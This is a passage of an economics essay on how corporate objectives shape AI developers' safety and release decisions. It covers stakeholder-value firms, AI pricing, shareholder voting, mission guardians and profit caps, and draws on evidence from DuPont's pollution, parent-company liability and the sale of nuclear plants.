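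Gan's numbers depend heavily on his inputs. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario. He then sets the strength of the rivalry so that three labs choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. At that speed, the value of another month of delay far exceeds the labs' other reasons to hurry, so rivalry has to make up the difference. The model shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but it gives no evidence that real rivalry is that strong.

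If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing rivalry first achieves 69% of the improvement, and the average share from removing rivalry across both orders is 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no level of rivalry produces the assumed speed.

The claim that a lone developer would be careful enough also depends on what these models leave out. With one lab, Gan's formula gives the same result as the common rule, but he notes that this rule ignores customers' gains and any losses outside the labs. The rule sets the best pace for the owners, who would lose everything they have in a catastrophe. A single developer that bore only part of the harm could still move too fast, as in the first section's example.

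Merging developers would therefore do little about fraud or cyber attacks against outsiders. It could also leave customers worse off when a system fails, because they would lose the protection that a second seller gave the desert town.

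## The case for giving stakeholders weight in the developer's objective

Limiting the number of AI developers would weaken the race between them, but the remaining companies could still ignore what their customers and workers lose when a system fails. Magill and colleagues instead propose a stakeholder firm, whose objective is to maximise the combined gains of its shareholders, customers and workers. In the simplest version of their model, this firm takes exactly the right amount of risk.

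Many executives already accept the general idea of giving stakeholders weight. Magill and colleagues cite a 1995 article on a survey in which chief executives were asked whether a company should serve all its stakeholders or put shareholders first. In Japan 97% chose all stakeholders, as did 84% in Germany, while 76% in the United States and 70% in the United Kingdom put shareholders first. But a manager told to serve all stakeholders needs a rule for when their interests conflict.

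### What a stakeholder firm maximises

In the two-outcome model, let CS be the customers' surplus and WS the workers' surplus in the good outcome (g) or the bad one (b). As before, the firm earns a profit R, pays γ(π) for a probability π of success and discounts future gains by the factor δ. Stakeholder value is

δ[π(CS_g + WS_g + R_g) + (1 − π)(CS_b + WS_b + R_b)] − γ(π).

A dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Shareholder value is the same expression without the CS and WS terms.

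Proposition 2 of the paper shows that in an economy with one firm, identical customers and identical workers, the result is Pareto optimal if the firm maximises stakeholder value. Customers' payments are the firm's revenue and workers' wages are its cost, so prices and wages cancel when the gains to the firm, its customers and its workers are added together. The sum is total welfare, so the firm chooses the investment that maximises it.

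The same cancellation removes the motive for monopoly pricing. Suppose a developer raises a subscription from $20 to $25. Each remaining subscriber loses the $5 that shareholders gain, so the transfer leaves stakeholder value unchanged. But some customers who valued the service at more than it costs to provide will unsubscribe, which lowers stakeholder value. The developer therefore charges competitive prices even without competitors.

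In the desert town, a seller that values its customers' gains as much as its own profit compares the cost of refrigeration with the $2,000 that the produce is worth to everyone, instead of the $1,000 that the seller earns. It therefore reduces the chance of failure from 9.1% to 4.8%. Its owners earn about $17 a day less than they could, and its customers gain about $43 a day.

### Why a subsidy may not work

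A government could try to get the same result by subsidising the refrigeration. Magill and colleagues agree that this would work in principle, but doubt that a government could direct the subsidy at the right spending. A firm reduces its risks through maintenance, quality control, better materials and the time managers spend organising the work. An outside agency would struggle to separate these costs from ordinary production costs, and a firm could relabel ordinary spending as risk reduction to collect the subsidy.

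AI developers would present the same difficulty. Better training data can make a model both more reliable and more capable, so an official could not easily tell how much of the data's cost to count as safety spending.

The argument also assumes that customers and workers can see what the government cannot. That is plausible for an engineer who knows her company skipped a test. A subscriber knows much less about how a developer tests its models, and probably less than a regulator who can demand documents.

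The argument also does not rule out paying for results. If the town paid the seller $1,000 for every day the produce stayed fresh, the seller would choose the 4.8% failure rate, and nobody would have to inspect the refrigerator. The town would need to know the size of the consumer surplus, but a stakeholder firm needs to know that too.

### Putting a price on what customers and workers gain

Shareholders can follow the value of their stake on the stock market, but no market price measures consumer or worker surplus. Magill and colleagues therefore propose two new kinds of property. A consumer right would let its holder buy the firm's product at whatever price the firm later charges. A worker right would let its holder work for the firm at the going wage. People could trade both, as they trade shares.

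Customers would need a right to buy from the firm, so the price of a right would measure how much access to the product is worth beyond the product's price. This works only if rights are slightly scarce. If every customer already held one, nobody would need to buy one, and the price of a right could settle anywhere between zero and that amount.

Suppose the desert town has 1,000 identical residents, who together gain $1,000 in consumer surplus on a normal day. The right to shop for one day is worth about 95 cents if the chance of failure is 4.8%, and 91 cents if it is 9.1%. A manager who cut back on refrigeration and let the risk rise to 9.1% would save $60 a day, but the firm's expected revenue and the total value of the 1,000 rights would each fall by $43. The combined value of shares and rights would therefore fall by $26, so anyone could see that the decision was bad.

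Rights holders would also need votes, or the manager could ignore them. Magill and colleagues consider a rule that requires every group to consent to a change of management but lets the groups pay one another for that consent. An outsider who found a plan with a higher total value could then compensate any group that stood to lose and win every vote. The threat of replacement would keep the manager pursuing the objective.

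Managers would also need stronger incentives. If they can secretly divert money meant for investment, the bonus that stops them has to reflect the whole social gain from success, which is larger than the gain in profit.

### When customers differ

The stakeholder objective remains optimal if customers and workers differ from one another, but the prices of the rights no longer measure it correctly. Each price reflects the gain of the least interested holder, who would sell if the price were any higher. Keener customers gain more than that, and the price leaves out the difference.

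Suppose that half of the town's residents gain $1.60 on a normal day and the other half gain 40 cents. Total consumer surplus is still $1,000, but every right sells for a price based on the 40-cent gain. A manager who maximises the value of shares and rights therefore counts only $400 of consumer surplus and accepts a 6.7% chance of failure, which is between the profit-maximising seller's 9.1% and the ideal 4.8%. AI customers range from students to hospitals, so this undercount could be large.

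A firm could raise the price of the rights by issuing fewer of them, but this would shut some people out. *Reforming Capitalism* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2010), an earlier version of the theory, shows that the firm can always issue some number of rights that leads to a better result than profit maximisation. In the hardest case, the least interested customers and workers gain nothing from dealing with the firm, so the rights would be worthless if the firm issued enough for everyone. Withholding a few gives the rest a small price. The manager then invests a little more, and the benefit exceeds the loss to those who no longer have access.

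### When rivals can replace the product

Competition creates a problem for the stakeholder objective. In Proposition 3, one large firm with a risky technology competes with small firms whose technology is certain. The large firm maximises its profit plus the value it adds for its own customers and workers, taking its rivals' output as given. Prices are again competitive, but the firm now spends too much on its own success because it overlooks that rivals produce more, and do more for customers, when it fails.

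Adding a rival to the desert town example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose that when the seller's produce spoils, the rival brings vegetables by truck at a cost of $1,250 per unit. The town buys about two thirds of its normal supply at that price and gains $800 after paying for it. A failure therefore costs the town $1,200 instead of $2,000, and the best failure rate rises to 7.7%. The stakeholder seller stays at 4.8%, because it still compares $2,000 of value on a normal day with none on a bad one. The profit-maximising seller stays at 9.1%. In this example the town is about $8 a day worse off with the stakeholder seller than with the profit-maximising one, because the extra refrigeration costs more than it is worth.

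An ideal firm would count the effect on its rivals' customers, workers and owners. Magill and colleagues reject this as unrealistic, since a firm that cared about its rivals' profits would have little reason to compete with them. They suggest giving customers and workers less than full weight instead. Proposition 4 shows that a weight slightly below one does better than full weight, under a condition on how rivals respond. The lower weight lets the firm raise its prices a little, but the harm is small compared with the saving on excessive investment. In the example of the town with the truck, the right weight is one fifth.

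The two limits partly offset each other, because rights understate what customers gain and a firm with competitors should count only part of that gain.

The right weight for an AI developer's customers depends on how easily they could switch. Customers who could get an equally good model at the same price from another developer lose little in an outage and need hardly any extra weight. A hospital that has built its records system around one model needs more, because it may not be able to switch in time. A developer that gives its customers too much weight may overspend on stronger models as well as on safeguards.

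### Harm to people whom the firm does not count

Suppose spoiled produce also makes outsiders ill, as in the earlier version of the desert town, but the illness costs $4,000 instead of $1,000. A failure now costs $6,000 in total, and the best failure rate is 1.6%. The stakeholder seller stays at 4.8% because the people who fall ill are not its stakeholders. The table leaves out the rival's truck.

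| Whose losses the seller counts | Chance of failure | Refrigeration, per day | Expected harm to outsiders, per day | Net gain to everyone, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners only | 9.1% | $149 | $364 | $1,306 |
| Owners and customers | 4.8% | $209 | $190 | $1,505 |
| Everyone | 1.6% | $313 | $66 | $1,589 |

The stakeholder objective still achieves about 70% of the possible improvement, because the refrigerator that protects customers happens to protect outsiders too. Some AI safeguards work the same way. A developer that makes its agents less likely to delete files by mistake helps its customers and anyone else whose files those agents can reach.

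Other safeguards protect only outsiders. The stakeholder seller would not buy a sealed bin for spoiled produce that cost $50 a day, even if it prevented all the illness and so saved outsiders $190 a day. The AI equivalent is a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological attack. The filter may also refuse some legitimate questions, which annoys customers. A developer that gives customers full weight has more reason to loosen it than one that counts only the lost revenue.

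Counting customers can also make a developer release a dangerous system sooner. In the earlier one-period example, a safe system was worth $10 billion to its developer and $30 billion to customers, while an unsafe one did $100 billion of harm. Suppose that all the harm falls on outsiders. With a liability of $25 billion, a profit-maximising developer would release the system if the risk was below 28.6%, which was also the best limit for society. A developer that counted its customers' $30 billion as well would accept any risk below

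40/(40 + 25) = 61.5%.

The stakeholder objective makes the developer count all of the benefit but still only a quarter of the harm.

If the same developer had to pay for all $100 billion of the harm, its limit would return to 28.6%. It would also spend the right amount on safety, because it would value a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at $1.4 billion, as society does. No level of liability achieved both results for the profit-maximising developer. In this example, stakeholder value and full liability work well together, but each distorts some decisions on its own. The judgment-proof problem still rules out full liability for a trillion-dollar disaster.

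Magill and colleagues argue that a workable stakeholder theory must identify the affected groups, measure each group's benefits, set the groups' relative weights and give managers a reason to maximise the total. A firm can do this only for a limited number of groups close to it, so Magill and colleagues leave widely dispersed harm to governments. A developer could add the public to its stakeholders, but no market price would measure the public's expected loss, and it is unclear who would cast the public's votes.

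### How a socially minded developer would price AI

Giving weight to customers and workers also affects how widely a developer deploys its system. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) studies a single developer whose AI can do the work of a particular occupation. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Their starting point is Lerner's rule, a standard formula for the price that maximises a monopolist's profit:

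(P − MC)/P = 1/ε.

Here P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, a third of the price is profit, so the price is 50% above cost. For a socially minded developer, the rule becomes

(P − MC)/P = M/ε,

where M summarises its motives. In simplified notation,

M = 1 − μ + μG + λS.

The 1 stands for profit. The weight μ measures how much the developer cares about households' welfare, and subtracting it lowers the price because cheaper AI benefits more people. G is positive if the AI competes mainly with workers from poorer households and negative if it competes mainly with those from richer ones. S is the proportion by which the AI reduces workers' pay, and λ is the weight the developer gives to avoiding such losses.

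The developer charges more than a profit-maximiser, and so deploys its AI more slowly, when μG + λS is greater than μ, meaning that concern for the workers who lose outweighs the benefit of wider access. This is most likely at the start. G and S both shrink as workers leave the occupation and as the developer sells more AI, because each further price cut then benefits many users and hurts fewer workers. Concern about wages therefore justifies a gradual introduction but not a permanent restriction.

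To estimate the prices, Lehr and Restrepo imagine an AI that can replace workers at half their cost in each of 525 American occupations. They assume 4% of the affected workers move to other work each year. A developer that cares about household welfare would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, while one that cares about wages would give up $1 of profit to save the average displaced worker $2. The table shows how far the price exceeds cost.

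| What the developer values | At launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total benefit to households | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, household welfare and stable wages | 33% for the lowest-paid jobs, 15% for the highest-paid | 20% |

The profit-maximising developer raises its markup over time because the workers who compete with its AI gradually leave. A government that could set the price, and cared equally about welfare and stable wages, would start with a markup of 7% for the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1% for the highest-paid, and would later remove it. Even the socially minded developer charges a higher markup than the government would, because it still wants some profit.

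Concern for the poor hardly affects these results. The average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, so protecting cashiers' wages is an inefficient way to help the poorest people, many of whom have no job. When Lehr and Restrepo make the developer's preference for redistribution ten times stronger, the markup for low-paid jobs rises by only about one percentage point.

They conclude that a socially minded monopolist does best by not exploiting its market power, except possibly in the very short run. They also oppose taxing AI to protect jobs, because high prices already restrict its use. The case for slower deployment is stronger when several developers compete, because competition has already pushed prices close to cost. Wider access then brings smaller gains, while the harm to displaced workers remains. A tax system that redistributes more income weakens the case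 for slower deployment, because it gives the developer less reason to worry about wages.

These figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any company's behaviour. They also exclude the risks that matter most to whether developers take too much deployment risk, because Lehr and Restrepo limit their conclusions to AI that is narrow or well aligned and poses no existential danger.

If using the AI harms outsiders, the advice to cut prices can be wrong. Suppose a unit of AI costs $10 to supply and does $5 of harm to people outside the market. The best price is $15, because at that price customers buy only what they value at more than its full cost. With the long-run markups in the table, a developer that cares only about profit charges $15. One that also cares about household welfare, but overlooks the outside harm, charges $12. Use nearly doubles, and each additional unit costs society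 more than it is worth to the buyer.

The formula can include such harm as a further cost. If the developer gives outsiders a weight of one half, the same as other households, it adds $2.50 to its cost of $10. A 20% markup then brings the price back to $15. The developer sets the right price in this example only because its concern for society extends to everyone the AI affects.

### Owners who would accept less profit

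Outsiders' interests can also enter a company's objective through its owners. Shareholders are also citizens and parents, and some would accept a lower dividend for a safer world. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that a company should serve what its owners want, which may differ from the highest share price. They propose that shareholders vote on company policy.

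Their argument applies when shareholders care about other people and the company cannot fully separate the harm it does from the way it makes money. If it could, the company could maximise profit and leave its owners to spend the proceeds on good causes. That does not work when preventing harm is much cheaper than repairing it. For example, once a developer has published a model that helps people build weapons, its shareholders cannot undo the release by donating their profits.

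Investors sometimes press a company to change what it does even if this makes the company less valuable. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, say that the usual theory, in which shareholders want only a higher market value, struggles to explain why. In a talk with the same title, Zingales (2019) asks whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off unwanted gas, even at the expense of market value.

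Owners may also have selfish reasons to want the developer to make less profit. Suppose that an early release would add $10 billion to a developer's profit but cost other listed companies $15 billion in cyber attacks. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would vote for the release. But a pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, would gain $100 million and lose $150 million, so it should vote against it.

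The same difference appears when the harm falls on strangers and only conscience can restrain the owners. Suppose a release would earn $10 billion for shareholders and cost outsiders $20 billion. A small investor who owns a millionth of the company would gain $10,000. If her vote decided the matter, she would reject the release as long as she valued a dollar of other people's money at more than about a millionth of a dollar of her own. A founder with a tenth of the shares would gain $1 billion, and would reject the release only if she valued other people's dollars at more than about 9% of her own.

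Shareholder votes are therefore most likely to restrain a developer with many small or diversified owners, and do much less if a few founders control most of the votes. Unlike stakeholder value, shareholder voting can protect people who have no dealings with the company, but only as far as the owners share those people's losses or care about them. The owners also need to know how dangerous a release is before they vote on it, but a developer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous capability secret.

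## The case against relying on stakeholder objectives

A stakeholder firm takes better risks than a profit-maximising one because its managers maximise the total benefit to all stakeholders, not just profit. Most critics accept this reasoning but doubt that managers would pursue that total when nobody can check it, or that a company's financiers, suppliers and staff would let them. Some also fear that trying this would delay laws that protect the public better.

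### Managers who answer to everyone

The economist Michael Jensen objects that a company with several objectives has no way to choose between them. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), he proposes that managers pay attention to every group the company depends on, but settle conflicts by choosing the option that adds most to the company's long-run value.

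Suppose that postponing a release by a month would cost shareholders $100 million and customers $50 million, and would spare the public $130 million of expected harm. If every dollar counts equally, the delay is a net loss of $20 million. A manager who gives harm to the public a weight of 1.2 can present the same delay as a gain of $6 million. Unless someone fixed the weights beforehand, she can defend either decision, including the one that suits her own career.

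Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, also sees the lack of a clear mission as an obstacle to the stakeholder firm, and adds two more. One is deadlock, which could occur if investors, staff and customers on the board could each block a release. The other is a shortage of pledgeable income, the part of a project's return that a company can credibly promise to its investors.

Suppose, for example, that a data centre costs $10 billion and would bring in $12 billion for investors and $5 billion of benefits for other people. If the board may give up as much as $3 billion of the investors' return to benefit stakeholders, investors can rely on only $9 billion and will refuse to fund the project. The $17 billion is then lost to everyone unless the founders put in their own money or give investors more control.

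Tirole concedes that shareholder value also leads to biased decisions. He therefore considers other ways to protect people who don't control the company, such as contract terms that forbid particular actions, the option to leave, and fixed payments that don't depend on the company's success. These could help a hospital that buys an AI system or an engineer who works on it. They don't protect outsiders, who have no contract with the developer and no relationship to leave.

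Magill and colleagues answer the accountability objection with a measure that outsiders can check, the combined market value of the firm's shares and of tradable rights for its customers and workers, so a manager could no longer choose the weights to suit herself. But this measure would leave out the public's $130 million, the item the manager in the example adjusted.

Jensen's rule has a similar gap. The textbook chapter *Resolving the Conflict* quotes his claim that it makes society as well off as possible, "apart from the possibility of externalities and monopoly power". An AI developer may well have both. Long-run value is also hard to check. Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it will eventually benefit shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess them (Weiss 2026, *Aligned Structuring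 of AI Startups*). In court, a director who invokes long-run value is therefore almost as hard to challenge as one who invokes stakeholders. Shareholders influence directors mainly through their votes and the share price.

### How a mission wears away

Hart and Zingales want companies to serve their owners' wider interests, but they also explain why companies often stop doing so. They call the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments over time "amoral drift".

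Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by abandoning its safety commitments offers $110. A shareholder with one share would give up $50 to avoid causing that change, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But one share among millions almost never decides the outcome. If the chance that hers does is one in a thousand, she weighs 5 cents of expected guilt against a $10 gain, so she sells, and the others do too. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this and abandon the commitments themselves. Many directors also mistakenly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

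A founder can guard against such a bid by writing the commitments into the company's charter, issuing shares with extra votes, or giving control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these measures take power from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they do not address the main threat at private AI companies, which have few scattered shareholders. That threat is from "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who own a large stake in the company's future profits and whom it cannot easily replace.

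Conventional investors still matter. Venture capital funds hope that one or two great successes will pay for their many failures, so they have reason to encourage risky strategies. Tallarita (2024) adds in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* that AI companies need so much money that investors can demand a say in strategy before they provide it.

A supplier that earns a fixed fee wants a reliable customer, but one that also owns part of the company gains more from bold strategies and can threaten to withhold something essential. The Harvard article cites a remark by Sam Altman that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft, then its main supplier of computing power and a large investor, cut off its servers.

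Start-ups often pay staff partly in shares because they are short of cash. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million in a developer that is considering an early release. The release has a 95% chance of raising the company's value by a fifth and a 5% chance of ruining it. On average she gains $280,000, and if the company fails she can soon find another job. A colleague who earns only a salary gains nothing from success and could lose his job. Giving a voice to staff with large shareholdings may therefore strengthen the demand for profit instead of balancing it.

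The article's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The article describes its account as speculation. Staff with valuable shares had a financial reason to want him back, but some may simply have trusted him or seen no good reason for his removal.

A board that resisted all this pressure could still lose interest in the mission, and Tallarita asks who would then hold it to account. No contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to dismiss one. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and they lack the staff to do it well. A public benefit corporation's intended beneficiaries have no right to sue its directors either.

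One reply is to change what staff and owners gain when the company drifts from its social goals. The Harvard article considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on safety results, and issuing bonds that the company need not repay if it meets those goals. If a developer borrowed $1 billion this way, abandoning its safety commitments would cost its owners $1 billion. That should deter them from a reckless release worth $600 million, but not from one worth $10 billion.

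Both ideas also need a trustworthy judge of whether the company has kept its commitments. Few lenders would accept the terms of such a bond. Share awards of this kind typically pay out after three years, which may be before a slow-developing danger appears.

### Guardians who bear none of the cost

Insulating the board from financial pressure creates the opposite danger. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) studies what it calls self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where such guardians work alongside investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

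A guardian without shares loses nothing when the company gives up a profit. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion and do an expected $500 million of harm to outsiders. It should go ahead, but the guardian would be blamed for the harm and so has a reason to block it. The company can't easily correct this with a bonus, because it has no agreed measure of the benefit to society. Well-meaning guardians may also miss a danger that the founders would see, since outside directors, as Weiss points out, usually know less about the product.

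When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever controlled operations and finance, while the board oversaw the social mission and protected the brand. Unilever and the board kept their conflicts private for two decades. In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the Ben & Jerry's licence in Israel because it objected to sales in the West Bank.

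At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it also published disappointing results around that time. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman endangered investors' money and, in their view, may well have made the company less safe.

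Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Two failures among three companies are also thin evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's case is an imperfect comparison. The company's board took a position on a political conflict, whereas guardians who withheld a dangerous AI model would be preventing harm from their company's own product. The stakes differ too, because excessive caution about AI means losing money and useful services, while giving way could allow a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI.

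Supporters of guardians can point to successful companies controlled by foundations, such as the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter reply that the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the company's profits to fund medical research and charitable work, so the foundation's mission seldom conflicts with investors' interests. An AI developer's mission, by contrast, might require it to abandon its most profitable product.

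Investors can protect themselves by keeping the power to remove the guardians. Anthropic's investors have this power, which Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust that appoints most of the board. As of May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority must be.

Such a switch weakens the safeguard because investors have the most reason to remove the guardians when caution is expensive, which is also when the public needs them most. Suppose using the switch would cost investors $5 billion through bad publicity and trouble with regulators. Guardians who want to keep their power could then impose delays that cost investors up to $5 billion, but not a delay that costs $20 billion, even if it would prevent $100 billion of harm to outsiders.

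Fried and Reiter think investors are unlikely to remove guardians when humanity really is in danger. That is plausible if the investors recognise the danger. If they think the guardians are exaggerating it, they will consider the board unreasonable, which is the situation the switch exists for.

Even guardians with full power can control only their own company. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that a more cautious company gives up.

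### What a profit cap does to the appetite for risk

A company can also limit how much its owners can gain. OpenAI once did this by capping investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. The idea is that people with some concern for others may resist a small temptation but not an enormous one.

Weiss tests the idea on an imaginary start-up worth $100 million with two equal owners, each of whom can veto safety decisions. They are considering a safety feature that would also benefit the public. It is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average it adds $5 million, so an owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million.

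The table shows what one owner expects to gain or lose under different caps on his total payout. The last column adds an invented alternative, a risky release with an even chance of raising the company's value to $300 million or wiping it out.

| Cap on the owner's payout | Safety feature | Risky release |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 | −$2.5 million |
| $50 million | −$2.5 million | −$25 million |
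| $500 million | +$2.5 million | +$25 million |

The $500 million cap is too high to matter, so the owner wants both the risky release and the safety feature. With a $50 million cap, he can lose from either choice but cannot gain, because his half of the company is already worth that much. He opposes the release, and he also opposes the safety feature unless he cares enough about the public to accept the loss. With a $5 million cap, his payout is the same whether or not the safety feature pays off, so even a slight concern for others would win his support for it.

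A cap on returns limits an owner's gains but not their losses. A capped owner who cares about their average payout will therefore never benefit from a gamble with the company's value that would lose an uncapped owner money on average, and will refuse some gambles that an uncapped owner would accept. This makes the company less likely to risk its own survival, but may also lead it to turn down safety research with an uncertain payoff.

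Some releases are dangerous to outsiders but carry no risk for the company. Suppose a release would certainly add $10 million to the start-up's value but has a 1% chance of causing outsiders $5 billion of harm, none of which the company would pay for. An uncapped owner gains $5 million from the release, while an owner with a $50 million cap gains nothing. A slight concern for others is then enough to make the capped owner refuse, as the cap's designers intended.

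Capping shareholders' returns works only on people who profit mainly through their shares. According to Weiss, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey he cites of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cloud company with capped shares could still profit by selling computing power to the developer, and might press it to grow faster. A cap should have more effect on staff, whose gains come mostly from their shares, but it also makes them harder to recruit. Weiss notes that if investor pressure led OpenAI to restructure, as news reports claimed, its caps were probably low enough to matter.

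### Profit under better rules

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) oppose stakeholder governance out of concern for stakeholders. In 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, endorsed the idea that companies should serve everyone they affect. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect little from such promises, because investors choose directors and companies often tie directors' pay to the share price.

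They also think the promises do damage. Leaders who claim to serve everyone become less accountable to shareholders, which hurts the company's performance. The public may also mistakenly expect companies to protect it voluntarily, which could delay reforms that would offer real protection. The alternative is to let companies pursue profit under laws that forbid the worst conduct and make them pay for the harm they cause. These laws would also bind developers that have made no promises.

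Suppose AI causes $10 billion of harm a year, a voluntary promise would reduce this to $9 billion, and a law due in three years would reduce it to $3 billion. Over those three years, the promise would prevent $3 billion of harm. But each year it delayed the law would add $6 billion of harm, so the promise would do more harm than good if it delayed the law by more than six months.

Promises might hasten laws rather than delay them, since a developer that already pays for expensive safeguards would benefit if the law imposed the same cost on its rivals. Tallarita accepts that corporate structures could be improved. He wants AI companies to disclose as much about their ownership, pay and major contracts as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the power and a financial reason to enforce the company's mission. But he warns governments that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves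 could be a fatal mistake.

Hart and Zingales argue against pure profit-seeking on the grounds that no government can make companies pay for every harm. A profit-maximising developer also has a reason to block laws that would restrain it. If a rule would cost it $2 billion a year, it gains from any lobbying campaign that blocks the rule for less. Leaving companies to pursue profit and laws to prevent harm therefore works only if companies cannot weaken those laws by lobbying, or if their managers care about something besides profit when they lobby.

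## How much of the loss returns to the firm

A profit-seeking developer will be careful if it expects to pay for most of the harm it could cause. The case for letting companies pursue profit under good laws therefore depends on the company bearing the cost of a bad release, through courts, fines, insurance premiums, lost customers or a lower share price. In the earlier example of safety spending, a developer that paid for only a tenth of the harm left the probability of an accident ten times too high.

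Evidence from older industries is mixed. One chemical company found it profitable to pollute for decades, and factories polluted more when the law shielded their parent companies from liability. But American nuclear plants did not become less safe when profit-seeking companies bought them.

### A bill that arrived decades later

For sixty years the American company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, at a plant in West Virginia. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales teaches, executives discussed the problem after evidence suggested that the chemical caused birth defects in laboratory animals. The company then increased production, and stopped only in 2013 as lawsuits mounted. The damage eventually cost it around $1 billion.

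Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, investigated why DuPont did this, using internal documents that came out in court. They ruled out ignorance, bad luck and poor governance. Given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, polluting was the best choice for shareholders, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

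A later version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* attributes the failure of the courts mainly to delay. Suppose that a company could spend $100 million today to prevent $400 million of harm to health. If it does nothing, it will certainly have to pay $1 billion, but only in 30 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to paying $57 million today, which is less than the cost of prevention, so the company pollutes. If the bill arrived after five years, it would be equivalent to $621 million today, and the company would prevent the harm. A company can therefore profit from pollution even when it eventually pays more than the value of the harm it did.

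Regulators and public opinion also failed to restrain DuPont, because the company controlled most of the information about the chemical. In the published version of the study, Shapira and Zingales (2026) examine when lawsuits, regulation and reputation all fail at once.

AI developers also hold most of the information about their products' dangers. The delay may be much shorter for some AI harms, since the victim of a cyber attack often notices within days or months. It could be long for harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of skills among users. DuPont is a single case that stands out because deterrence failed so badly, so we can't infer from it how often deterrence fails. But it shows that a company can do enormous harm for profit without being judgment-proof. Closer supervision by shareholders would not have helped, because the pollution served their interests.

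### When the law shields the parent company

A parent company does not usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts. In 1998 the United States Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision changed the law in only some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere already protected parent companies.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this difference to compare changes in emissions at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with changes at those whose parents did not. The added protection increased toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries appear to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, rather than producing more.

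This is better evidence of cause and effect than the DuPont case, because a court decision changed who would pay while the factories stayed the same. The effect is modest, but the decision removed only one layer of liability. The subsidiaries still risked their own assets and had to obey environmental rules.

The study suggests that an AI developer could reduce its own incentive to prevent harm by putting a dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Factories report emissions every year, so researchers can detect a change of a few per cent, but nobody could detect a similar change in the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

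### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold power at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that changed hands with reactors that did not. It found little evidence that safety got worse after the change, and some measures of safety improved. The reactors that changed hands also produced more electricity.

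A likely reason is that many of the faults that make a reactor dangerous also force it to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million of revenue each day it is idle, so its owner has a reason to maintain it well even if nobody sues. An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent outages and embarrassing errors, because they drive customers away.

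Government inspectors and insurers also supervised the new owners closely. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium to what the inspectors find (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Hausman's result therefore shows that the profit motive can work well inside a strict system of safety rules, but not that it could replace one. Her data contain no meltdowns, so they measure everyday safety and warning signs rather than the risk of a disaster.

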